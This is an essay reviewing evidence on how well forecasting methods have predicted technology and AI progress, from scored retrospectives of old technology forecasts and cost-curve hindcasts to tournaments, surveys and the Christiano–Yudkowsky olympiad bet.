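The questions in the first two years of the project stayed open for 109 days on average and at most 418. Many were about kinds of events that had happened before, such as elections and credit downgrades, so forecasters could look up how often they occur. Training in base rates may help less with transformative AI, since people disagree about which past cases resemble it. The almanac experiments resemble forecasting transformative AI even less, because someone already knew the value of every quantity and most of its parts.

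The forum post proposes an experiment on splitting. Four forecasters would make 70 forecasts in total, spending 20 minutes on each, and would be told at random whether to split the question or judge it as a whole. The equal time would deal with the commenter's objection, but the experiment would be too small to reliably detect an improvement as small as the one from training, which was only about 0.01 to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. If scores on individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two sets of 35 forecasts has a standard error of about 0.05. To detect an improvement of 0.02 from splitting, each set would need around 800 forecasts.

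Until someone runs a larger test, forecasters can at least check some parts of their forecasts. *Decomposition by Causal Forces* suggests holding back some of the later historical data on each part and testing how well the earlier data predicts it. A forecaster can do this with the price of computing or the growth of a company's revenue, but not with Carlsmith's premises.

Even a clear result from questions that resolve within a few months might not apply to forecasts about 2050. Over longer periods, people get worse both at guessing the whole answer and at estimating its parts, and none of these experiments measured how quickly either error grows.

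## Which methods have predicted technology well over decades?

Forecasts that extend a measured trend have the best record, although most of the evidence concerns quantities people had already measured for years, such as the cost of solar power. Testing new long-range forecasts would take decades, so researchers have mostly scored old ones. The scores depend heavily on what counts as a success, and the old documents rarely show how the forecaster reasoned.

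### Scoring a thousand old forecasts

Carie Mullins led one of the largest of these efforts for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team's 2012 report extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents from universities, companies, governments and other public sources. The team judged 2,092 of the forecasts specific enough to assess and checked 1,055 against later evidence. Forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion, and six of the eight forecasting methods did significantly better than a theoretical random guess.

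*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) examined nine attributes of each forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts overall, but expert forecasts had the highest number of events that happened, regardless of timing. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

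Under their scoring rule, as Kott and Perconti (2018) describe it in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, a forecast succeeded if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the predicted wait. If an expert in 1990 predicted a technology for 2000 and it arrived in 2005, the forecast failed even though the technology did arrive, because the window ran only from 1997 to 2003. By this rule, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-range forecasts.

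It's hard to say whether 14% is good. The window for success widens with the predicted wait, so a 30-year forecast can be off by nine years and still succeed. If an event were equally likely to happen at any time between now and twice the predicted wait, it would land in the window 30% of the time by chance. If half the predicted events never happened, that would fall to 15%, about what the long-range forecasts achieved. Different assumptions can give a very different baseline. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) writes that he doesn't find the random-guess comparisons in these studies convincing.

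Nobody assigned methods to questions at random, so the advantage of quantitative methods may also come partly from the subjects people used them on. A forecaster can extend a trend only if someone has been measuring it, and things that people measure every year may be easier to predict by any method. Forecasts about computers and robots, for instance, were more accurate than others, and the reason was unclear from the data.

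Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, commissioned a follow-up restricted to long-range forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) set out to check at least 400 of them, and trend analysis again beat expert opinion. This time accuracy did not differ by time frame, but a sample with no short-range forecasts can't show the drop in accuracy between short and long range. Muehlhauser found the follow-up hard to learn from too.

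### How one study found 14% and another 76%

Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more favorable conclusion about long-range forecasts. They took 81 predictions about ground warfare technology from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a military adventure novel. Nearly all the predictions were for 2020. Ten senior Army scientists scored them from 0 to 1, each judging only predictions in fields they knew. The average score was 0.76.

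A prediction counted as fully true if the technology existed anywhere by 2020 as a tested system, as a commercial product, or even in experimental use, no matter how early it had arrived. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research goes well" became a plain claim that the technology would exist. Removing them could have lowered the forecasters' scores, but accepting any arrival date up to 2020 is far more lenient than requiring a date close to a predicted year.

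In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel score 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had said in 1967 were "very likely" to appear before the end of the century. Kott and Perconti also describe a study of 18 statements made in 1981 about mental health care. The forecasters expected nine of the developments to happen and nine not to, and 30 years later 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

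| Study | Years ahead | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 1–10 | Event within 30% of the predicted wait | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | The same | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | About 20–30 | Technology exists by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Albright | 33 | Panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% |
| Mental health study | 30 | Event happened or not, as predicted | 72% |

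The success rates can't be ranked because the forecasters answered questions of different difficulty under different rules. Kott and Perconti's list also contains forecasts that contradict each other. In the novel, an aerial gunship has an electromagnetic gun, while the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon predicted that no ground or air platform would have one. At least one of these forecasts had to be wrong, so the list could hardly have scored 100%.

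None of the scores penalises a forecaster for failing to mention an important technology. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their study and of the field. A list of twenty inventions that all arrive would score perfectly even if it left out the one that changed warfare most.

Differences within a study are more informative, since the same people scored all the forecasts. Kott and Perconti's predictions about gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright suggested that forecasters in 1967 could already see computing power rising steadily and its cost falling. If so, people did best when they had a trend to extend, whether or not they wrote down a formula.

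Kott and Perconti chose not to compare their five sources, partly because it would be unfair to score a novelist on accuracy. O'Hanlon had worked through the science behind each technology, which is closer to causal analysis than writing a novel is. But a comparison would have been weak evidence about the sources' methods, because there were only 81 statements across the five sources and some came from more than one.

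### Experts against cost curves

A comparison is fairer when experts and a formula forecast the same quantity for the same year. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) did this for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checking forecasts of each technology's 2019 cost against the actual cost. The experts had given their forecasts through elicitation, a structured procedure for getting people to state estimates and ranges. The models used only past data, on either the passage of time or how much of the technology people had installed.

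*Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, reports that the models' middle estimates were closer than the experts' for five of the six technologies. The models' ranges, meant to contain the true cost 90% of the time, also contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did. This fits earlier reviews, described in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021), which found that experts are often seriously overconfident about technology.

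Both methods overestimated 2019 costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this happened because policy and market forces changed the whole energy sector faster than past data or expert opinion had led forecasters to expect.

The models came closer in five of the six comparisons, but six is a small sample. If each method were equally likely to come closer, there would still be an 11% chance of the models doing so in at least five. The technologies also weren't independent, since the same policies helped several of them at once. The forecasts covered at most ten years, a much shorter period than a forecast for 2050 would. The researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

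People do not always underestimate technology. Kahn and Wiener expected more advances by 2000 than had occurred by then, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too early as too late.

In a more recent example, expert forecasts badly underestimated how fast battery prices would fall. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, a study of electric trucks, reports that a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts put the price of battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024. The study's preferred curve, in which the price falls by 28% every time cumulative production doubles and production grows by 60% a year, gives a price of $27 in 2050.

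But the curve gives a price of $27 in 2050 only if growth slows a great deal, and someone has to decide when that happens. If production kept growing at 60% a year, it would double about every year and a half, and the price would reach $27 around 2030 and about 30 cents by 2050. Deciding when growth slows is the same sort of choice that moved the dates in the AI Futures Project's models.

### Why the simplest curves do well

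Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested several such curves on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, with between 10 and 39 years of cost and production data for each. They used a method called hindcasting, in which they fitted each curve to the data up to some past date and compared its predictions with what followed.

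Two of the curves matter most here. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time:

cost = B × e^(−mt).

In Wright's law, it falls as people make more of the product:

cost = B × x^(−w),

where x is the total number of units made so far, t is time, and B, m and w are constants fitted to the data. Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law was close behind. Production usually grows roughly exponentially, which explains why they did about equally well. If x grows like e^(gt), Wright's law turns into Moore's law with m = w × g. The battery example shows the same thing. A 28% fall per doubling, with production growing by 60% a year, is a fall of about 20% a year, and someone with only a calendar could have fitted that.

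More complicated curves did no better. One that used both time and total production fitted past data well but made such large errors on later years that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Another with an extra variable did worse at long range. Both probably overfitted, meaning that their extra parameters matched chance patterns in the old data that didn't recur. Titotal similarly criticized AI timelines models with many parameters.

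Errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast under every formula. Using data up to 2009, Nagy's team predicted that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of about a factor of two either way. For 2030, they predicted 2 cents, with a typical error of about a factor of five. Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer, sodium and refined cane sugar were among the easiest to predict.

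The 62 technologies were also easier cases than a randomly chosen laboratory idea. Each needed at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data to be included, which excluded inventions that never reached the market. The results therefore show how fast a technology tends to improve once people are making and selling it. Predicting whether an invention will reach the market requires other evidence.

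### A trend is explicit, but it isn't causal

Fitting a trend to past costs is closer to forecasting from past cases, with earlier years of the same technology as the reference class, than to snap judgment or modular causal analysis. Anyone can inspect the trend, repeat the calculation and argue about the data, so its success doesn't support forecasters who go by their impressions. It doesn't support modular causal analysis either, because the trend contains no causal steps and someone can fit it without knowing why costs fell.

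Wright's law suggests a causal explanation for falling costs, that people learn by making things, so making more of them lowers the cost. If that is right, a government that doubles production should bring costs down sooner, whereas under Moore's law it would have to wait. The success of Wright's law is little evidence for this explanation, because production and time rise together in nearly all of Nagy's data and the two laws predict almost equally well. To test the explanation, researchers would need many cases in which production suddenly sped up, stalled or fell, and production rarely fell much in these data.

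Most of the expert forecasts in Meng's comparison probably came from considered overall judgment, not snap judgment. The experts answered within a formal procedure, and CMCC's summary describes them as making implicit judgments about what drives innovation. The comparison is therefore between considered overall judgment and fitted trends, and it doesn't test snap judgment or modular causal analysis.

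Sievert and colleagues (2024) provide the closest thing to a test of modular analysis in this literature. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, they ask experts to rate how complex each component of a technology is and how much it has to be customised for each site, rather than to estimate costs. The researchers then look up how fast costs have fallen for other technologies with similar ratings. When they tried this on onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%.

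This method is promising because it asks people only about what they can see and leaves the rate of improvement to data. However, three technologies is a small sample, all three reached the market, and a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to overlap with the truth. The method also needs many earlier technologies to show how complexity affects costs. Nobody has a similar set of past cases for the step from capable AI to a transformed society.

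Even where data exist, forecasts depend on the structure of the model. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen from water, produced materially different cost forecasts from the same learning rate, depending on whether it assumed that progress in one region or design helped the others. To choose that assumption, a forecaster needs a causal view of how knowledge spreads.

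The record therefore supports using a fitted trend for any step that has one. Cotra did this when she extrapolated the fall in computing prices. But she also had to estimate how much computation transformative AI would need, and the success of cost curves is no reason to trust that estimate.

### Were the famous futurists any good?

Two essays published in 2022 assessed individual forecasters instead of pooled forecasts and reached very different conclusions. Karnofsky paid a research firm to collect and score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He thought their record was fine overall, though Heinlein's was poor, and that it gave no good reason to dismiss long-range forecasting as hopeless.

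The blogger Dan Luu chose futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones, to avoid picking people who suited a conclusion, and found poor accuracy throughout the list. Many of these futurists applied one big idea, such as exponential progress in computing, to subjects they understood only superficially, and they seldom examined their earlier mistakes. Outside the list, he found better records among people who knew a subject deeply or took their errors seriously.

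Karnofsky and Luu reached different verdicts partly because they judged different people and partly because they asked different questions. Karnofsky asked whether the record was so bad that nobody should bother forecasting, while Luu wanted to know which techniques worked, so that he could judge new predictions from people with no record yet. Someone who is right a third of the time about difficult questions could pass Karnofsky's test and still be a poor guide to what will happen.

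They also disagreed about scoring, and Luu considered the scores behind Karnofsky's essay too generous. The scoring method can affect the results more than any fact about the futurists. For example, a writer might make 100 predictions, of which 10 are clearly right, 50 are clearly wrong, and 40 are so vague that a friendly reader could call them right. The writer's accuracy is 10% if the vague predictions count as failures, 17% if they are left out, and 50% if they count as right.

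Luu's finding about deep knowledge gives some support to forecasters who try to understand the mechanism. But he inferred people's habits from their writing when he already knew how their predictions had turned out, which makes it easy to see shallow reasoning behind the failed ones. A person with one big idea may also have a detailed causal argument for it, and splitting the future into steps doesn't help much if that idea determines every estimate.

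### Why the old records teach so little

Muehlhauser hoped to learn from past forecasts how far to trust long-range ones, but mostly failed, partly because some forecasts were vague. In 1964, forecasters predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which the growth of the internet made this true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources Mullins's team found for the actual number gave substantially different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

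Old forecasts also rarely included probabilities, so researchers usually cannot check their calibration. Kahn and Wiener did call their hundred innovations "very likely", but fewer than half arrived on time. Without a simple rival forecast made at the same time, researchers cannot tell whether the questions were easy. For example, a forecaster could be right many times by repeatedly predicting that the world's population will stay above five billion.

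Many forecasters had little reason to care about accuracy, since the organisers didn't plan to check the results. Muehlhauser also pointed out that studies of old forecasts can't establish why one method did better, because they aren't randomised experiments. He doubted that past exercises resembled the forecasts his own organisation had to make, which were about different kinds of events and made by people with different training.

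A commenter on *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a discussion of his essay, thought it was confused to ask whether long-range forecasting is feasible in general, because it is trivially possible for some questions and trivially impossible for others. The evidence on sugar prices and weapons supports this. So it matters more which past forecasts resemble those about transformative AI, and the historical record doesn't make that obvious.

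### World politics over 25 years

Philip Tetlock's study of political experts avoids most of these problems. He asked the experts for probabilities on clearly defined questions whose answers covered every possibility, so he could compare their forecasts with random guessing. Some questions were about events up to 25 years ahead, such as whether a certain state would deploy a nuclear weapon. But when his book on the study came out in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of the 25-year ones had. Most of the forecasts he called long-term in the book covered three to five years.

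Muehlhauser checked the book's scores and found that expert accuracy had moved toward chance, but by less than he had assumed. People often cite the book as evidence that expert accuracy falls to chance within five years.

In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues published results for forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose slow-moving subjects, the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which states would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes, even in the short term. Accuracy also fell faster over time for border changes.

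A plausible explanation is that a nuclear programme takes years of visible work, so specialists know which countries have started one, whereas a border can change soon after a government collapses. If so, understanding the mechanism can help forecasters over decades, provided the early steps are already under way and visible. The study didn't test this explanation, and "no change" is usually a good forecast for both subjects.

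Tetlock is also one of the few researchers who have measured how forecasters think. For his 2005 book, he used a questionnaire to distinguish experts who explain most things with one big idea from experts who draw on many, and the second group was more accurate. This agrees with Luu's impression of the futurists. But an expert with many ideas may combine them into a quick overall impression or estimate a chain of linked steps, and the questionnaire wasn't designed to distinguish the two.

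The technology studies recorded even less. Their labels, such as "expert opinion" and "trend analysis", describe where a forecast came from. Usually only one published sentence of the forecast survives, so nobody can now tell whether an expert in 1967 answered in a minute or spent a month working through the causes.

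## Which way of judging has predicted AI progress better so far?

AI specialists have predicted recent AI results better than superforecasters have, although both groups expected slower progress than occurred. It is harder to say which way of judging did better, because most studies sort forecasters by profession rather than by how they reached their answers. One early review did sort predictions by method, although it was meant to sort them by expertise.

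### A misread column

Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. (Stuart Armstrong is not the Armstrong who asked students about high school dropouts.) They reported that the 62 predictions by experts looked much like the 33 by non-experts. 34% of the experts' dates and 39% of the non-experts' dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had nothing to add about timing.

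According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the database column that Armstrong and Sotala used to identify experts actually recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and no column recorded expertise. The 62 "expert" predictions were those labelled "expert authority", which seems to mean an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's reliance on experts. The other 33 were based on causal models, trends, past cases and philosophical arguments, among other things. Armstrong and Sotala both accept that they made a mistake.

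The comparison was therefore roughly between unexplained judgment and explicit reasoning, and the predicted dates looked similar. But five people, including Kurzweil and Moravec, appear in both groups because they gave reasons in one place and not in another. Others who published no reasons may still have worked them out.

Similar dates also don't mean equal accuracy. Fifteen of the predicted dates had passed by 2012, and all fifteen predictions were wrong because nobody had built human-level AI. The database could therefore show that these early predictions were wrong, but not whether people who gave later dates were more accurate.

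Armstrong later regrouped the predictions by occupation. Researchers working on AGI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, so these researchers may have been optimistic before they became experts.

### Surveyed researchers and two contests

After AI Impacts' first survey in 2016, Grace's team argued in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) that AI researchers might have an easier task than political forecasters, because technology often improves at a regular rate. Respondents also expected machines to reach many narrow milestones within ten years, so researchers could soon use these forecasts to check how reliable individual experts were. For example, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to write a good high-school essay by 2026 and drive a truck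 by 2027. ChatGPT was writing passable essays by the end of 2022.

If the forecasts are well calibrated, about half of the milestones should arrive before their 50% dates, so an early arrival isn't necessarily an error. A fair test would cover every milestone, including those that machines haven't reached. Suppose researchers gave ten milestones a 50% chance by 2026 and another ten a 20% chance. They should expect machines to reach seven of the twenty, and either three or twelve would suggest poor calibration. Somebody would also have to decide which milestones count as reached, which can be difficult for one like writing as well as a person.

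The researchers gave much earlier dates for human-level AI after ChatGPT was released, which suggests that they hadn't expected a system like it.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a more exact test with professional forecasters. In 2021, they predicted the best score AI would reach by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition math problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they expected 12.7%, and that many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The actual best score was about 50%.

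The forecasters' predictions were too low again in 2023, but Steinhardt's own were close. The MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning that he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, so he had expected slightly too much. He had expected slightly too little on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, where the result was at his 66th percentile.

Accounts of the contests disagree about which group did worst. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the superforecasters underestimated it the most, and that machine learning researchers improved by the second year. It also reports that Steinhardt and the combined forecast of users on the prediction site Metaculus were the best calibrated. Steinhardt knew the field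 well, but the Metaculus crowd included many people who didn't work in it. The contests covered only a few benchmarks over two years, which is too little evidence to tell whether knowledge or method mattered more.

### The tournament's first results

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 persuasion tournament had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that superforecasters and AI experts had assigned to four AI results that later happened. The table's last column is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

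| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

These four results are not independent evidence, because they all depended largely on how quickly language models would improve. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1. The experts also thought each result was less likely than not, giving the four an average probability of 24.6%.

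Over all subjects combined, however, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million.

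In both fields, the experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. Enthusiasm for their own subject could therefore explain the AI experts' success, even if they understood what causes AI to improve no better than the superforecasters did.

Superforecasters and experts both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The choice of questions gave these rules some advantage, since many were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but the median still didn't beat the rule that extends the trend.

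The institute also checked whether forecasters' accuracy correlated with their views on long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried about the future. The accuracy scores are a crude measure of how well people judge AI, because they also cover bioweapons, nuclear weapons and renewable energy, and someone who understands AI very well could score badly by misjudging the price of hydrogen.

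The superforecasters' errors on MATH also don't show that their low estimates of extinction risk are wrong. As the skeptics in Rosenberg's study argued, AI can become very capable long before it gains control of physical resources, and a mathematics test can't show how long gaining that control would take.

The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Others cover employment and software's share of the American economy, so this group will test forecasts about AI's effects as well as its abilities.

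### Guesses, trends and reasons

In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people predicted AI's progress during 2025, and some also wrote down their reasons. Epoch AI analyzed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

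| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
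| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

In these records, the written reasons for the RE-Bench forecasts come closest to a comparison of methods. People who predicted less than 0.9 gave little reasoning, and one called their answer "a naive guess". People who predicted 1.2 or more tended to argue from causes, for example that companies would train their models heavily on tasks like these. People who predicted between 0.9 and 1.2 relied more on past rates of improvement, and the result fell in that range.

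That is only a small point in favour of trends, because it concerns a single benchmark, only a minority of respondents explained their answers, and those who wrote little may still have thought about the question. However, the analysis gives a similar explanation for why many people's forecasts on Cybench were too low. They had said that the tasks were hard instead of extending the trend in scores. Some also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking. That causal step was plausible but turned out not to matter enough.

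Causal reasoning led people to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified that were too high. They argued that its tasks suited the new reasoning models, that companies were competing for high scores on it, and that progress is usually fast in the middle of a benchmark's range. Epoch's writer thinks these arguments were broadly right and is puzzled that the score stopped near 81%.

The same writer made a wrong forecast by splitting FrontierMath into parts. About a quarter of its problems are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. If AI could solve most problems in the first two groups, it would score close to 75%, so in May 2025 the writer expected a score well above 50%. The actual score was 40.7%. The writer had chosen the wrong parts by assuming that problems harder for people are also harder for AI. AI can sometimes guess the answer to a difficult problem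 by an informal argument and fail on an easier one.

Forecasters were worse at predicting AI's effects than its benchmark scores. Although they expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else, they predicted only about half the revenue that the companies reached. They also predicted three times as much public concern as pollsters found. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. These ranges contained the actual revenue 58% of the time and the actual RE-Bench score 87% of the time.

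Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. One year of benchmark scores therefore doesn't show which group has the better view of the next twenty years.

### Stories with dates

Kokotajlo has twice published a detailed story about AI's near future. He wrote the first, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed some exceptions. Kokotajlo had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would reach human level at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen.

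Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's second story, so he had an interest in the first one's success. His standard was also generous. Both early events missed their dates by far more than 30% of the predicted wait, so they would have counted as failures in Fye's study. A reader who cares more about the general direction of events than their dates will probably agree with Alexander, since Kokotajlo anticipated developments that few people were discussing in 2021.

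Famous successes can also mislead as evidence because readers hear less about the failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred people each write a story that has a 5% chance of being mostly right. About five will succeed, and readers will hear about those five. Kokotajlo may also have succeeded because he knew the field unusually well. If other people who followed AI research closely in 2021 expected much the same things, writing the forecast as a causal story may have added little.

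*AI 2027* is a better test because thousands of people read it before the outcomes were known. Its authors graded it themselves in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the story. They published their predictions and results in a spreadsheet, so other people can check them.

The 65% figure depends on how the authors averaged their scores and which forecast they counted for the 80% time horizon. They averaged within categories first because seven of their fifteen numerical predictions were about computing. Counting every prediction equally gives higher scores, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. On the 80% time horizon, progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central path from their model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the path on their published graph, which contained an error.

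SWE-bench Verified was one of the worst misses in AI 2027. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted rise. The revenue prediction was close, at $18 billion a year for the leading company, compared with about $20 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion around October, rather than in June as predicted. AI 2027 also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the forecasters now think the lead was two months at most.

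*AI 2027* overestimated how much AI speeds up research, mainly because its starting estimate was too high. The AI Futures Project explained in a reply to a reader that METR hadn't yet published its study of AI's effect on programmers when *AI 2027* came out. By the end of 2025, the project's estimate of the speed-up was about what *AI 2027* had assumed for the start of that year. Extending trends more skilfully would not have corrected that starting estimate.

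The story's authors judged most of its qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on pace. AI agents that could order a meal or book a trip did appear, and few people used them. But some predictions were easy. The authors admit that a long passage about how companies train their models was already true when the story came out. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* also pointed out that nobody can grade the claims about whether AI systems have the goals their makers intended, at least until something goes wrong.

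The score may have improved since. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, someone who seems to be a co-author said revenue had moved further ahead of the story and valuation was roughly back in line with it.

One clear advantage of an explicit causal model over a story is that people can score its inputs separately. Alexander did this for Cotra's biological anchors, in a retrospective that another commenter on the grading post quotes. Cotra's estimates of company spending and the price of computing were close. But she had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and Alexander puts the true figure at 200%. Over four years, 200% a year compounds to an 81-fold improvement, and 30% to a 2.9-fold one. Her figure came mainly from a study of an easy image-recognition task, and she had said it was the input she was least sure of. Several smaller errors were in the same direction,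 so they added to the large one.

Predictions of very fast progress have also failed, though people tend to forget them sooner than the ones that came true. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several. Elon Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which the post's author judged mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and none did. Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that AI would prove theorems as well as he could by the end of 2025, and the author judged him wrong too. These are short public statements, so we can't tell how much analysis was behind them, but they show that whoever predicts the fastest progress isn't always closest.

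### The olympiad gold medal

In November 2021, Yudkowsky argued about the future of AI with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, and the two looked for something to bet on. They settled on whether an AI would be good enough by 2025 to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly six-problem contest for school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

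Christiano first said less than 4%. He explains on the page for the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he raised this after looking at actual problems and the scores needed for medals. Yudkowsky spent less time on his number and said he would have to think more before going higher.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI's experimental model worked under the same rules as the students, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or the internet. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

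Yudkowsky's less researched number was therefore closer. But Christiano's research had moved him in the right direction, from under 4% to 8%, so this is only weak evidence against doing research. Neither man expected a gold medal, but Yudkowsky had given it a 16% chance, twice Christiano's figure, so someone who trusted them equally beforehand could now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.92/0.84). Christiano thought it would be reasonable to adjust less than this, since neither of them had considered the question carefully.

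He made a separate prediction that held up. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and in 2025 both companies' systems solved five problems and failed on the sixth. Before the result, he had said that a gold medal without the hardest problem would change his mind less.

The most impressive analysis came from a commenter who had served on the jury of a harder competition. The commenter considered each type of problem separately, and thought that existing software could probably solve the geometry problems and that AI had a better than even chance of solving the easiest combinatorics problem by 2024. AI would then need to solve only one or two medium problems in algebra or number theory to win a gold medal. So the commenter thought a gold medal was far more likely than a solution to the hardest problem, and that Christiano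 had put the two probabilities too close together.

The analysis was right about the outcome but not about how OpenAI would achieve it. The commenter had imagined programs built for particular types of problem, whereas OpenAI said it had used a general-purpose language model. A causal analysis can forecast well even when the causes turn out to be different, so it is risky to trust its steps just because its conclusion came true.

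Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He didn't think it would be much evidence about whether trends are a reliable guide, because there was almost no trend in olympiad results to extend. Nor did he think it would be much evidence about whether progress is smooth in areas where companies invest heavily, because few had invested in proving theorems. These two questions were closer to what he and Yudkowsky had been arguing about, and they hadn't found a bet on either. When the result came in, one reader wrote that they had lost track of which models of the world the two men had disagreed about.
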